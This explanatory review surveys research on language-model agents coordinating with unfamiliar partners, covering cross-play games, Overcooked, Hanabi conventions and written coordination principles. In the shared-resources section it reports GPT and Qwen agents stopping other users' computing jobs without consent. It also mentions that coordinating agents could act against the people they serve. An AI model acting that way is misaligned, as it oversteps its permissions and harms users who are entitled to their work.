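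- If it is at most one half when u is 2, they earn at most 1.5 there, although they could earn 2.
- Otherwise, it must be exactly one half for some u in between. The players then match only half the time, whatever the second player does.

In each case, there is some u for which they lose at least 0.5 on average.

Shared randomness removes most of this loss. Suppose the estimates are off by at most 0.001, and a random draw that both players see sets their cut-off somewhere between 0.97 and 1.03. They choose differently only if the cut-off falls between their estimates, which are at most 0.002 apart, so this happens at most one time in 30. Sometimes both choose the slightly worse option, which loses them about 0.03. Their average loss is therefore below 0.07 for every u.

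Replies to the post point out that the draw may be unnecessary if near-ties are rare. If every u between 0 and 2 is equally likely and the estimates are this accurate, a fixed cut-off of 1 leads to a mismatch about once in 3,000 games. The draw helps when an adversary knows the players' plan and chooses u to make them fail, or when the players can't predict how often near-ties will occur. Anyone who can influence u must not see the draw first.

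Identical agents can also use shared randomness to take different roles. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, one that could handle six jobs and one that could handle two. All the agents had the same instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. If all nine chose the larger service, they completed only six jobs. With the best independent random choice, they would complete 7.29 on average. With a shared draw that assigned each agent to a service, they would complete eight.

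### Where strangers could get a trusted draw

The assistants can simulate a coin toss by exchanging random digits, as in Heller and Kuzmics's model, but only if both send them at the same moment. Otherwise, the one that sends second can choose the result. A cryptographic method prevents this by having each assistant pick a random number and first send a scrambled version of it, after which it can't change the number. They reveal the numbers once both have received the scrambled versions. One of them could still refuse to reveal its number after seeing that it has lost, so they also need a rule for that case.

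A public source that neither side controls would avoid this problem. For example, the assistants could use a service that regularly publishes random numbers. Two cars without a data link could use their number plates, though a company might choose plates that win more often. In either case, the two sides must already agree on which source to use, when to read it and what each result means.

The assistants must also agree to use a random draw at all. The first assistant expects 3 from a fair coin but gets 4 if they meet on Thursday. If its rule is to maximise the total, it can sincerely reject the coin as inferior. Developers could settle these questions beforehand, but a random draw can't settle them for agents that have agreed on nothing.

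### Language-model agents with their own goals

The Concordia contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners in situations where their goals only partly overlapped. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams entered. All agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote the code around it for functions such as memory and planning.

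The agents talked in ordinary language in five kinds of situation. In one, friends with different favourite pubs tried to meet in the same place, and any pub might close unexpectedly. In the others, they haggled over prices, decided whether to strike for higher wages, negotiated an alliance between villages, or played games such as the Stag Hunt on a reality show.

Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers evaluated the agents on 14 new ones, with some partners the teams had never seen. In some scenarios, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent, while in others the agent was a visitor in a group that behaved differently. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion,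 negotiation, coordination or following conventions.

These results are weak evidence about current models, because Gemma 2 9B was small and sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several participants also said their agents had scored much higher during practice, so they may have tuned the agents too closely to the public scenarios. All the agents used the same model, so they probably differed less than agents from separate developers would.

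Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested newer and much stronger models in 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. They compared one coordinator serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could communicate. They usually ran each version of a scenario 20 times. The table shows average results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best achievable result.

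| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for code changes before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. In all four settings, the coordinators had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly. Each team consisted of copies of one model, so the teams did worse even without differences between developers.

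The code queue shows how much a common rule can help. There wasn't enough time to include every change, so the agents should have started with the most valuable ones. But in pairs of changes that a team included, the more valuable one came first only 19 to 49 percent of the time, no better than a random order. The coordinators put the more valuable change first in 97 to 100 percent of pairs. When the researchers told every agent the order of priority and had a team leader drop the last change, the teams achieved 97 percent of the best possible value, more than the coordinators. Teams did about as well without a leader if the agents had clear enough instructions. However, agents that can coordinate with strangers could also do so against the interests of the people they serve.

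In conflicts over the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Opus 5 also spread the benefits among users more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. The score measured only the total value of completed work, so a team that preferred equality could lose points even if it coordinated well. But a preference for equality can't explain the whole gap in scores, because many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

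Other failures occurred because agents acted before reading their messages. In the group orders and bookings, the agent that made the final decision had almost always been sent the user's request, but had it in view in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases and blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. With the block, Opus 5 teams fulfilled the request in 73 percent of their rerun cases, compared with 46 percent without it. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when they couldn't send messages (81 percent, compared with about 70 percent on the same runs). They could still coordinate through the shared calendar and patient notes.

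## Tests of language-model agents with unfamiliar partners

Hayler and colleagues paired models from different developers, but in games where both players always receive the same reward, so an agent never has to find out what its partner wants. The Concordia contest and the tests with shared resources did not pair models from different developers.

The researchers used nine small games, each built around one difficulty. In some, such as the narrow passage, the players must take different roles. In others, such as Cat and Dog, they need a code, and in others they must pick the same one of several similar options. The researchers tested two kinds of agent. A text agent is a model that reads the rules and chooses each move on its turn. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program for both roles before the game starts. The researchers told both kinds that they would play with independently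 developed partners and should aim for a high cross-play score. Text agents are expensive to run, so the researchers paired different models in only a few games and otherwise tested GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with copies of themselves.

### One light and two "natural" readings

In the game Cat and Dog, Alice can show Bob the animal for a sure total of 5, or signal with a light, which could earn or lose them 10. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that neither light code was better than the other and that showing the animal was very safe. It still turned on the light to try for 10, reasoning that an action usually stands for the first option, so "on" should mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light as an active warning and called "on for dog" the natural convention. It guessed dog without considering whether to quit, and the pair lost 10. Similar arguments can be made for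 almost any code, so finding one is poor evidence that a partner will choose the same code.

In a later round with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, pairs of different models earned about 2.9 on average, well below the 5 that a pair earns by showing the animal. Gemini 3.1 Pro always showed the animal when playing Alice, unlike its predecessor. The sample is small, with five games for each pairing and role.

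Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same position 100 times to see how it usually acted. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max turned on the light whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not learn the animal from the light, even if he was a copy. They may have made this mistake because a model playing Alice sees only one animal per game. It can treat "on" as the obvious signal for whichever animal it sees, without ever comparing the two cases. Grok failed in 53 percent of games with its own copy, about as often as if Bob had tossed a coin. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, used the best strategy, nearly always showing the animal as Alice and quitting as Bob when they saw only the light.

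GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75 percent of the time. When told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5 percent of the time and turned on the light for either animal. Trusting a code with a copy is reasonable if the code is stable. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, always used "on for cat" and coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2 acted as if it also had a stable code, but it didn't. The two small models also became less careful and showed a dog only about half the time.

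The wording affected the models' choices even when the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models showed the animal more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo showed it less often. Qwen3-14B quit more often instead, and even more often when it read the rules in German. Two agents could easily differ in this way, for instance if they open the same website in different languages.

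Newer models and longer reasoning did not consistently improve results. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting took Claude Opus 5 from never showing the animal to showing it 74 percent of the time, and Grok 4.5 from 26 to 49 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6 to 11 percent, far below the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9, because the model more often imagined that it and its partner shared a convention.

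Text agents did better when they could see the results of earlier rounds. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, with levers instead of animals, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 when each played with a copy of itself. Always revealing the right lever would have earned 50. So these models could develop a code during play, at least with a partner that reasons the same way.

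### Programs written in one pass

A program that plays both roles would fail in self-play if it used "on" for both animals, so code agents avoided that mistake, but they still chose arbitrary codes. The table shows average scores for programs by five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast). Each model wrote six programs per game.

| Game | With its own copy | With another program by the same model | With a program by a different model | Safe plan |
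|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Ten rounds with levers | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Ten rounds, scrambled signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 50 |
| Narrow passage | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | none |
| Fragile bridge | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 | none |

Some models were more consistent than the averages show. In Cat and Dog, separate programs by GPT-5.2 scored 9.5 together, and separate programs by Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 10. With programs by other models, they averaged −3.0 and −1.6, respectively. Even a developer who tested programs from many independent runs of one of these models, rather than copies of one program, would have seen almost no sign that it coordinated poorly with other models.

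Many programs relied on order, putting cat before dog and "on" before "off", so that "on" meant "cat". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean "cat". Strict alphabetical order also makes "off" mean "cat", because "off" comes before "on". In German, alphabetical order reverses the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The ten-round game produced three incompatible plans. Grok matched signals to levers in the order in which the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini used alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek revealed the lever in the first round and then used a square for "same as last time" and a circle for "changed". If Grok's program is paired with Gemini's, every guess is wrong and they lose 100 over ten rounds. Each round's result shows that the code has failed, but Grok's program doesn't use the history because its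 author expected other models to also follow the prompt's order.

A program by Claude Opus 4.5 and one by GPT-5.2 failed to coordinate at the narrow passage because they followed opposite conventions. In Opus's program, the player heading right waits for the other, while in GPT-5.2's that player goes first. If Opus's program controls the player heading right, both players wait. If the programs swap roles, both players try to enter the narrow tile and the rules block them.

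In the fragile bridge game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stand on it for two turns in a row, and they lose 1,000 if it does. Some programs failed even when paired with copies of themselves. One by DeepSeek gave the lead to the player whose past moves came first in alphabetical order, but this rule can't choose a leader while both players have made the same moves.

### When a label competes with a payoff

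A name or a mark can help strangers make the same choice, as heads did for Schelling's players, but it can also add a second plausible answer to a game that had only one. Hayler and colleagues built two games to test this. In the first, one lever has the highest reward, 1.01, and another has a big red arrow. In the second, Alice learns which of four columns is active and picks a row. Bob sees the row and picks a column. They receive the reward in the chosen cell only if it is in the active column. Each row has one cell with a reward of 1, one with 1.01, and two with no reward.

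| Alice's row | Column that pays 1 | Column that pays 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 |

If both players match letters to numbers in order (A for 1, B for 2 and so on), they always earn 1. If both use the best cells (B for 1, D for 2, A for 3 and C for 4), they always earn 1.01. But if Alice follows the second plan and Bob follows the first, then when column 1 is active, Alice picks B, Bob reads it as 2, and they earn nothing. The 0.01 difference between the plans is tiny compared with the loss from a mismatch.

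Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the best payoff. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the label in all six of its programs for the lever game and in three of six for the letter game. The other models also switched between following the label and choosing the best payoff.

The same conflict appeared in Tiny Hanabi, a toy card game with a single best plan. Under that plan, the first player must choose A for card 2 and C for card 1, but alphabetical order suggests the reverse. Programs written by different models averaged 6.5, although a safe plan scores 8. In an altered version with two equally good plans, they averaged 9.5 by using the alphabetical one. In theory, the altered version is harder for strangers because the payoffs no longer single out one plan, but it was easier for these models because alphabetical order no longer conflicted with the payoffs.

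### Programs that their authors could test

Chirra and colleagues got much better results from coding agents, which are language models that use programming tools to write, test and revise a strategy in the form of a program. Each agent worked alone for up to two hours. It could run test games only between its own programs, and it had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code. It was told to aim for good play with independently written partners, not the highest self-play score. The wording of these instructions varied between runs so that programs could not match merely because the agents had read identical prompts. The finished programs played without further help from the model.

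The main tests used Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In Overcooked V2, two cooks earn 20 for each correct dish and lose 20 for each wrong one, but only one of them can normally see the recipe. The layouts differ in how this cook can pass it on:

- In "demo cook" layouts, the informed cook can put the first ingredient into a shared pot, which shows the partner what to add.
- In "grounded" layouts, a button displays the recipe for 5 points, much as Alice can pay to show Bob the animal.
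- In "test-time" layouts, the only signals are arbitrary, such as where the informed cook stands or puts an object. The pair has to form a convention during play, using the outcome of each delivery as feedback.

In Yokai, players look at face-down cards and move them until each colour forms a connected group. The table shows average cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method or model.

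| Setting | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai, 9 cards | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
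| Yokai, 16 cards | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

These are the highest known cross-play scores in both games. The largest gains came in the test-time layouts, where ordinary self-play agents had done worst. In the simple test-time layout, self-play agents scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with agents from other training runs, because each misread signal led to a wrong dish. In Yokai with nine cards and imperfect memory, both models also beat pairs of people, who had averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

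Programs written by models from different developers also worked together. Chirra and colleagues report that mixed pairs scored above the best earlier method's cross-play throughout Overcooked V2 and Yokai. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 formed the best mixed pair. Some other pairs scored well below self-play, and weaker models did poorly even when paired with programs they had written separately. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 8 and 4 in the two test-time layouts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 53 and 83.

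### How the programs learned a partner's signals

The programs used several methods to agree on a code in the test-time layouts. In one program by Claude Fable 5.1, the informed cook always stands on the left for one recipe and on the right for the other. The partner starts with 17 hypotheses about what carries the signal, including the cook's position, the direction the cook faces, and nothing at all. After each delivery, it updates the probability of each hypothesis according to how the signals changed.

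In a program written by GPT-6 Astra, the informed cook also learns. It places a marker, watches which ingredient its partner adds to the pot, and reuses markers that had the right effect. The recipe changes only after a delivery, so if the signal changes after cooking has begun, the partner treats the new signal as a correction. The partner can then put the unwanted dish aside instead of serving it.

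Agents could test such ideas only on programs they had written themselves, so some wrote programs to stand in for unfamiliar partners. Claude Fable 5.1 built partners with other signalling habits and found that some could not interpret its two-marker signal. It revised its program to try another signal whenever the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in, then checked that partners working at half speed did not trigger the switch. One invented partner, which signalled by the number of markers, remained incompatible. This resembles training with varied partners, except that the model chose the variations by reasoning about what a stranger might do.

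### Why the two studies disagree

Chirra and colleagues used newer models, let them revise their programs and chose different games. To separate the first two changes, they also had three models write a program in a single pass, as in the earlier study. Averaged over the six Overcooked V2 layouts, the cross-play scores were:

| Model | Written in one pass | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −40 | 66 |
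| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 152 | 170 |

Revision helped the weaker models most, while GPT-6 Astra beat the best earlier training methods in nine of ten settings without revision. One very bad layout lowers GPT-5.6 Luna's first figure. The programming tools made little difference on their own. The agents' first drafts, written before any feedback, beat single-pass programs in only 8 of 30 comparisons, but their revised programs did so in 25.

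Differences between the games probably also affect how well the agents coordinate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both studies, relied on the light about nine times in ten as a text agent in Cat and Dog, yet its programs for Overcooked V2 worked well together. Unlike a single game of Cat and Dog, Overcooked V2 provides many clues, such as which cook can reach the plates, and hundreds of steps in which to notice and repair a misunderstanding.

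Testing in self-play also doesn't reveal the problem with using the light in Cat and Dog, because either light code outscores showing the animal. An agent could discover the problem only by reasoning about it or by writing a partner that uses the opposite code. Nobody has published results on Hayler's nine games for coding agents that revise their work, so it isn't clear whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would avoid using the light.

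More capable models are not automatically more compatible. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, stronger models scored higher with their own copies, but the gap between self-play and cross-play scores also grew. The stronger models were better at whichever task the instructions set, including building a private convention.

### Is common training data a shared history?

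Models from different companies learn from much the same public text, so they may not be true strangers to one another. In the simplest case, they would have read about the benchmark and remembered how to play it. To check for this, Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six Overcooked V2 layouts, draw them and explain what makes each one hard. No model could reproduce a layout exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.71, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.66, and GPT-6 Astra, which could not name a single layout, scored 0.10. GPT-6 Astra's programs still averaged 170 in cross-play over those layouts, close to the 176 averaged by Claude Fable 5.1's programs.

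The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. In cross-play, GPT-6 Astra scored 66 in Block Grid and 77 in Pipeline Cook, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 64 and 75. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 and 80 with their own copies but only 31 and 36 with agents from other runs. Because the kitchens did not exist when the language models were trained, remembered solutions can't explain the models' lead over the self-play agents in cross-play.

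Neither test rules out a broader version of the objection. Two models that have never seen Block Grid may still share programming habits, a sense of which plan is simplest, and training text that describes people cooking together. This common text can partly substitute for a shared history by suggesting the same few conventions to both models, and a new layout doesn't remove that advantage.

Hayler's results show how limited this advantage can be. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 must both have been trained on a lot of text about lights, warnings and alphabetical order, yet they reached opposite conclusions. The shared text suggested several possible codes to each model but did not indicate which one the other would pick. Shared text seems to help most when the situation or later feedback can show which code to use, as in the kitchens.

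How much the objection matters depends on who the partner will be. Chirra and colleagues point out that people dealing with strangers also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. An AI agent's future partners will often be other language models, and with them it can legitimately rely on common text. But the same scores can't be expected with an agent that learned purely by trial and error, or with older industrial software, because in Overcooked V2 and Yokai the programs were paired only with programs that language models had written.

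### Describing a maze to a partner

Agents that can talk to each other still need shared conventions. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents copies of the same maze and hid a random half of the cells in each copy. The agents had to find a route by talking, and each could see only its own map, the rules and the conversation so far. The maze was useful because people can describe one in several ways, such as by rows and columns or by its shapes, so partners have to align their descriptions before they can combine what they know. Unlike most earlier work on cooperating language models, the study did not assume that both agents ran on the same model and software.

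In one failed conversation, two Grok-3 agents used coordinates without agreeing on whether the row or the column came first. The first agent's map showed an open path at row 1, column 2. The second agent's map hid that cell but showed a wall at row 2, column 1. If the first agent reports that (1, 2) is open and the second takes the first number to be the column, the second will look at the wall and conclude that its partner is wrong, even though both have read their own maps correctly. They could find the mismatch by comparing a cell that both can see and whose row and column numbers differ, but an agent would have to suspect a problem before checking. Both agents ran on the same model, so shared training did not ensure that they read coordinates in the same order.

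*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) uses a similar task in which the agents must agree on every move. According to the prompt, their combined maps contain enough information and they don't need to explore. This rules out missing information as a reason for failure, but the agents must still work out a common way of describing the maze.

### Reasoning too far, or not far enough

Agents can also fail to coordinate because the depths at which they reason about each other don't match. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested this with level-k agents of three fixed depths, using a language model to make each prediction. A depth-0 agent reacts to the situation without modeling its partner, and each deeper agent assumes its partner reasons one level below it.

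In the simplest test, two agents chose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds, and each earned 5 whenever they chose differently. They began after a round in which both had chosen the same option and could see only the partner's last choice. The depths then work out as follows:

1. A depth-0 agent sees that its partner chose A, so it switches to B.
2. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A.
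3. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

Two agents of equal depth therefore both switch or both stay, and fail again. Agents of depths 0 and 2 also fail to coordinate, because both switch. Only agents of neighbouring depths coordinate. The table compares the two groups in this game, in a narrow grid where one agent must step aside for the other, and in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen.

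| Pair | Points in the choice game (at most 75) | Steps in the narrow grid (limit 30) | Steps to deliver a soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depths, or 0 with 2 | 0 | 30 | 84–100 |
| Neighbouring depths | 75 | 7–8 | 44–51 |

A depth-2 agent does worse than a depth-1 agent if its partner has depth 0, so more reasoning is not always better. The experiment isolates this effect by using one model, Llama 3.3 70B, for every agent and fixing the depth through the surrounding software. It does not show how far models from different developers reason about a partner when nobody sets the depth.

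Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It predicts the partner's next move at all three depths and tracks which predictions are correct. One version always relies on the depth whose predictions have had the fewest errors so far. In the choice game, this version scored 70 or 75 points with partners of fixed depth. When paired with a copy of itself, it scored zero because the two agents kept revising their estimates in the same way at the same time.

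A second version picks a depth at random, favoring depths that have predicted well. Each wrong prediction multiplies a depth's weight by about 0.37. If depths 0 and 2 are wrong once and depth 1 is right, the agent has about a 58 percent chance of picking depth 1 in the next round. This version did slightly worse than the first with most fixed partners, but averaged 68 points with its own copy. The random choice lets identical agents act differently, as private coin tosses do at the narrow passage.

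Depth mattered less when agents had more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two, and a setting that made the model's answers more random, clashing pairs averaged between 35 and 66 points. Some neighbouring pairs did worse than before, with averages as low as 47. The randomness helped pairs that would otherwise have repeated the same mistake, but disrupted pairs whose predictions had been right.

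## Written conventions in place of shared experience

Developers who can't train their systems together can still give them the same text. It may contain general principles, such as "don't rely on an arbitrary code", or specific conventions, such as "light on means cat". In Cat and Dog, the principle leads Alice to show the animal, which earns 5 whether or not Bob has the text. The convention earns 10 if Bob has the text too. If he doesn't and guesses at random, it earns 0 on average, so Alice should use the convention only if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to have the text.

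### General principles

Hayler and colleagues wrote by hand a short text of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and added it to the models' prompts. It requires an agent to check each plan for arbitrary conventions before acting. The agent should avoid a plan if a different signalling code would work equally well, or if two players in the same position could swap the roles the plan gives them. According to the text, most plans rely on some convention, so the agent has to judge whether a particular one is arbitrary or essential.

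With this text, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 earned 5 in every game of Cat and Dog, whichever model they played with. Without it, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9. When examples of good play from three other games replaced the principles, pairs of different models averaged about 4.8, but some still lost 10 by misreading the light. The text also stopped longer reasoning from lowering scores. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini averaged 4.9 with the text and 0.9 without it.

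In tests where each model played with a copy of itself, the definition lowered the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. Grok's failure rate in Cat and Dog fell from 53 percent to zero.

These counts don't show that scores fell in the ten-round game with levers. Copies of Grok and of GPT-5.2 had averaged more than 80 points by forming a code during play, but with the definition, both models revealed the lever every time and scored exactly 50. Their failure rates fell to zero only because the researchers counted a game as failed at 49.5 points or less. At the fragile bridge, Grok's average score improved from −150 to −16 because the bridge collapsed less often, but its failure rate rose from 14 to 30 percent, as each copy now waited for the other to step on first. A rule against arbitrary roles doesn't help much here, because players can't finish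 the game without dividing the roles somehow.

The definition had less effect on models that wrote a program before the game. The table shows average scores for programs by different models.

| Game | Without the definition | With the definition | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Ten rounds with levers | 25.5 | 36.2 | 50 |
| Ten rounds, scrambled signals | 51.2 | 43.7 | 50 |
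| Narrow passage | −21.8 | −16.0 | none |
| Fragile bridge | −146.9 | −93.4 | none |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best plan | 6.5 | 6.6 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two best plans | 9.5 | 7.1 | 8 |

Only the changes in the first and last rows are clearly larger than chance variation. In the last row, the definition made coordination worse. The programs had been coordinating well through alphabetical order, and the definition discouraged them from using it without getting them all to adopt the safe plan. Hayler and colleagues found that the models revised their programs in response to the definition but rarely covered unusual situations.

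### A definition found by search

Hayler and colleagues also had language models search for a better definition, starting from five one-sentence candidates. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5.4 changed a promising candidate by adding, removing or rewording a point, or wrote a new one from scratch. To score a definition, the researchers had Grok 4.1 Fast write programs for Cat and Dog and the fragile bridge without seeing it. A critic then revised each program to comply with the definition, and the researchers paired the revised programs with one another.

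A new candidate first had to beat its parent on one of the two games, with both starting from the same unrevised programs. If it passed, the researchers tested it on both games. They kept it unless another candidate did at least as well on both and better on one. Telling GPT-5.4 about particular failures did not help, because it often produced rules that fitted only those failures. Asking for several very different proposals and picking one at random worked better.

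The winning definition is about a third as long as the handwritten one. Agents following it should prefer actions that would make sense under several plausible readings by a partner, and avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses a specific unstated reason. Alice should make a similar calculation about the light.

Although the search used only programs, the new definition also helped Grok when it chose its own moves during play, more than the handwritten one did. Programs written by different models improved modestly. Neither definition raised the models' scores in a small version of Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards.

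One failure in that small version shows what a general principle leaves out. Gemini 3 Pro wanted GPT-5.2 to play a red 1, so it pointed out both 1s in GPT-5.2's hand. The other was a yellow 1, which was useless because a yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would hint only at cards worth playing, so it played the older 1, which was the yellow one, and lost the team's only life. Its assumption is a standard convention among experienced human players, but Gemini hadn't followed it.

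### Hanabi and the H-group conventions

In full Hanabi, the players build a pile for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a pile scores a point, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight hints and gets one back for each discard. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on a pile, the team loses one of its three lives, and in the studies below, a team that loses all three scores zero.

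In a two-player game, a player never has more than ten different hints to choose from. Experienced players therefore attach extra meaning to hints. The best-known system comes from the H-Group, an online community of players. Its beginner's guide calls a player's oldest unhinted card the "chop", which the player will normally discard next. A hint is usually either a play clue, which promises that a card can be played, or a save clue, which protects a card from being discarded. Under the "Good Touch Principle", players give hints only about cards that will eventually be useful.

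A hint can apply to several cards, but normally only one is its focus. According to the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, the focus is the chop if the hint includes it, and otherwise the leftmost card receiving its first hint. Players can save only the chop, and only for certain reasons, for example because it is a 5 or the last remaining copy of a card the team needs.

In an example that Chirra and colleagues used to test language models, the red, green and blue piles have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple has reached 2. Bob has five cards, none with a hint. Alice tells him that his second-oldest card is a 4. Under the rules of the game, Bob learns only the number. But by convention, the hint must be a play clue because it didn't include his chop, the card he would discard next. The yellow 4 has already been played and the purple 4 can't be played yet, so the card is a red, green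 or blue 4, and Bob can safely play it without knowing which. If the 4 had been his chop, Alice might have meant only that he should keep it.

### Playing with partners that follow the conventions

Chirra and colleagues tested how well agents play with Will-Hanabi, a bot from the Hanabi community that follows the H-group's beginner conventions (Level 1). They also used bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) that are modelled on human play. Coding agents wrote their programs either with no guidance on conventions or with the Level 1 text and its worked examples. Those given the text were also told that their partners would follow it. The table shows average scores in two-player games.

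| Agent | With separately produced agents of the same kind | With Will-Hanabi | With bots modelled on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 3.96 | 13.60 |
| Self-play with a large entropy bonus | 24.43 | 4.41 | 11.64 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.76 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without the text | 19.43 | 12.09 | 17.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the text | 21.11 | 19.98 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, without the text | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
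| Claude Fable 5.1, with the text | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| Hybrid method, using GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.97 | 21.75 |
| Hybrid method, using Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.98 | 21.69 | 20.98 |

Will-Hanabi scores 21.05 with itself, so Claude Fable 5.1 with the text scored almost as well as a partner that follows exactly the same rules. The agents trained with a large entropy bonus had the best cross-play score among themselves but did very poorly with the bot, because their training had not made them compatible with conventions that people wrote down.

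Claude Fable 5.1 earned 86 percent of the points in a test of recalling these conventions without access to the H-group's documents, so the text did more than supply missing information. Part of the gain from 14.87 to 20.25 may come from knowing that the partner used the conventions, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of having the rules and examples at hand.

Weaker models sometimes did worse with the text. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs, when paired with their own copies, averaged 13.8 without the text and 1.5 with it, and their score with Will-Hanabi also fell slightly. GPT-5.5's score with Will-Hanabi rose from 7.1 to 10.1, but its separately written programs did worse with one another. Four strong models were also better at recalling the conventions than at applying them. They earned 83 to 89 percent of the points for recall, but 42 to 75 percent for worked examples like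 the one about Bob's 4.

The text also let the models make joint moves that they almost never found without it. One is the finesse, which needs three players. Suppose the red pile is empty, Bob's newest card is a red 1 and Carol holds a red 2. Alice gives Carol a hint about her red card. Bob sees that Carol can't play it yet, infers that he must hold the missing red 1, and plays his newest card even though he has had no hint about it. Carol then plays the 2. Without the text, GPT-6 Astra's programs started a finesse in 0.35 percent of the situations that allowed one and never completed one. With it, they started one in 43 percent and completed one in 32 percent. Three copies of Will-Hanabi completed one in 48 percent.

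### Combining the text with training

Programs that follow the text still score lower with their own copies than neural networks trained in self-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long series of moves. Trained networks do this well, but developers can't simply hand them a text. The hybrid method uses the program as a guide while a network trains in self-play with an entropy bonus. Training minimises

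L(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ · L_CE(θ), where L_CE(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a_code | τ)].

Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and L_SP is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the team's score rises. τ is everything a player has seen and done so far, a_code is the action the program would choose at that point, and π_θ(a_code | τ) is the probability the network gives this action. E is the average over the network's own games, and λ is 0.2.

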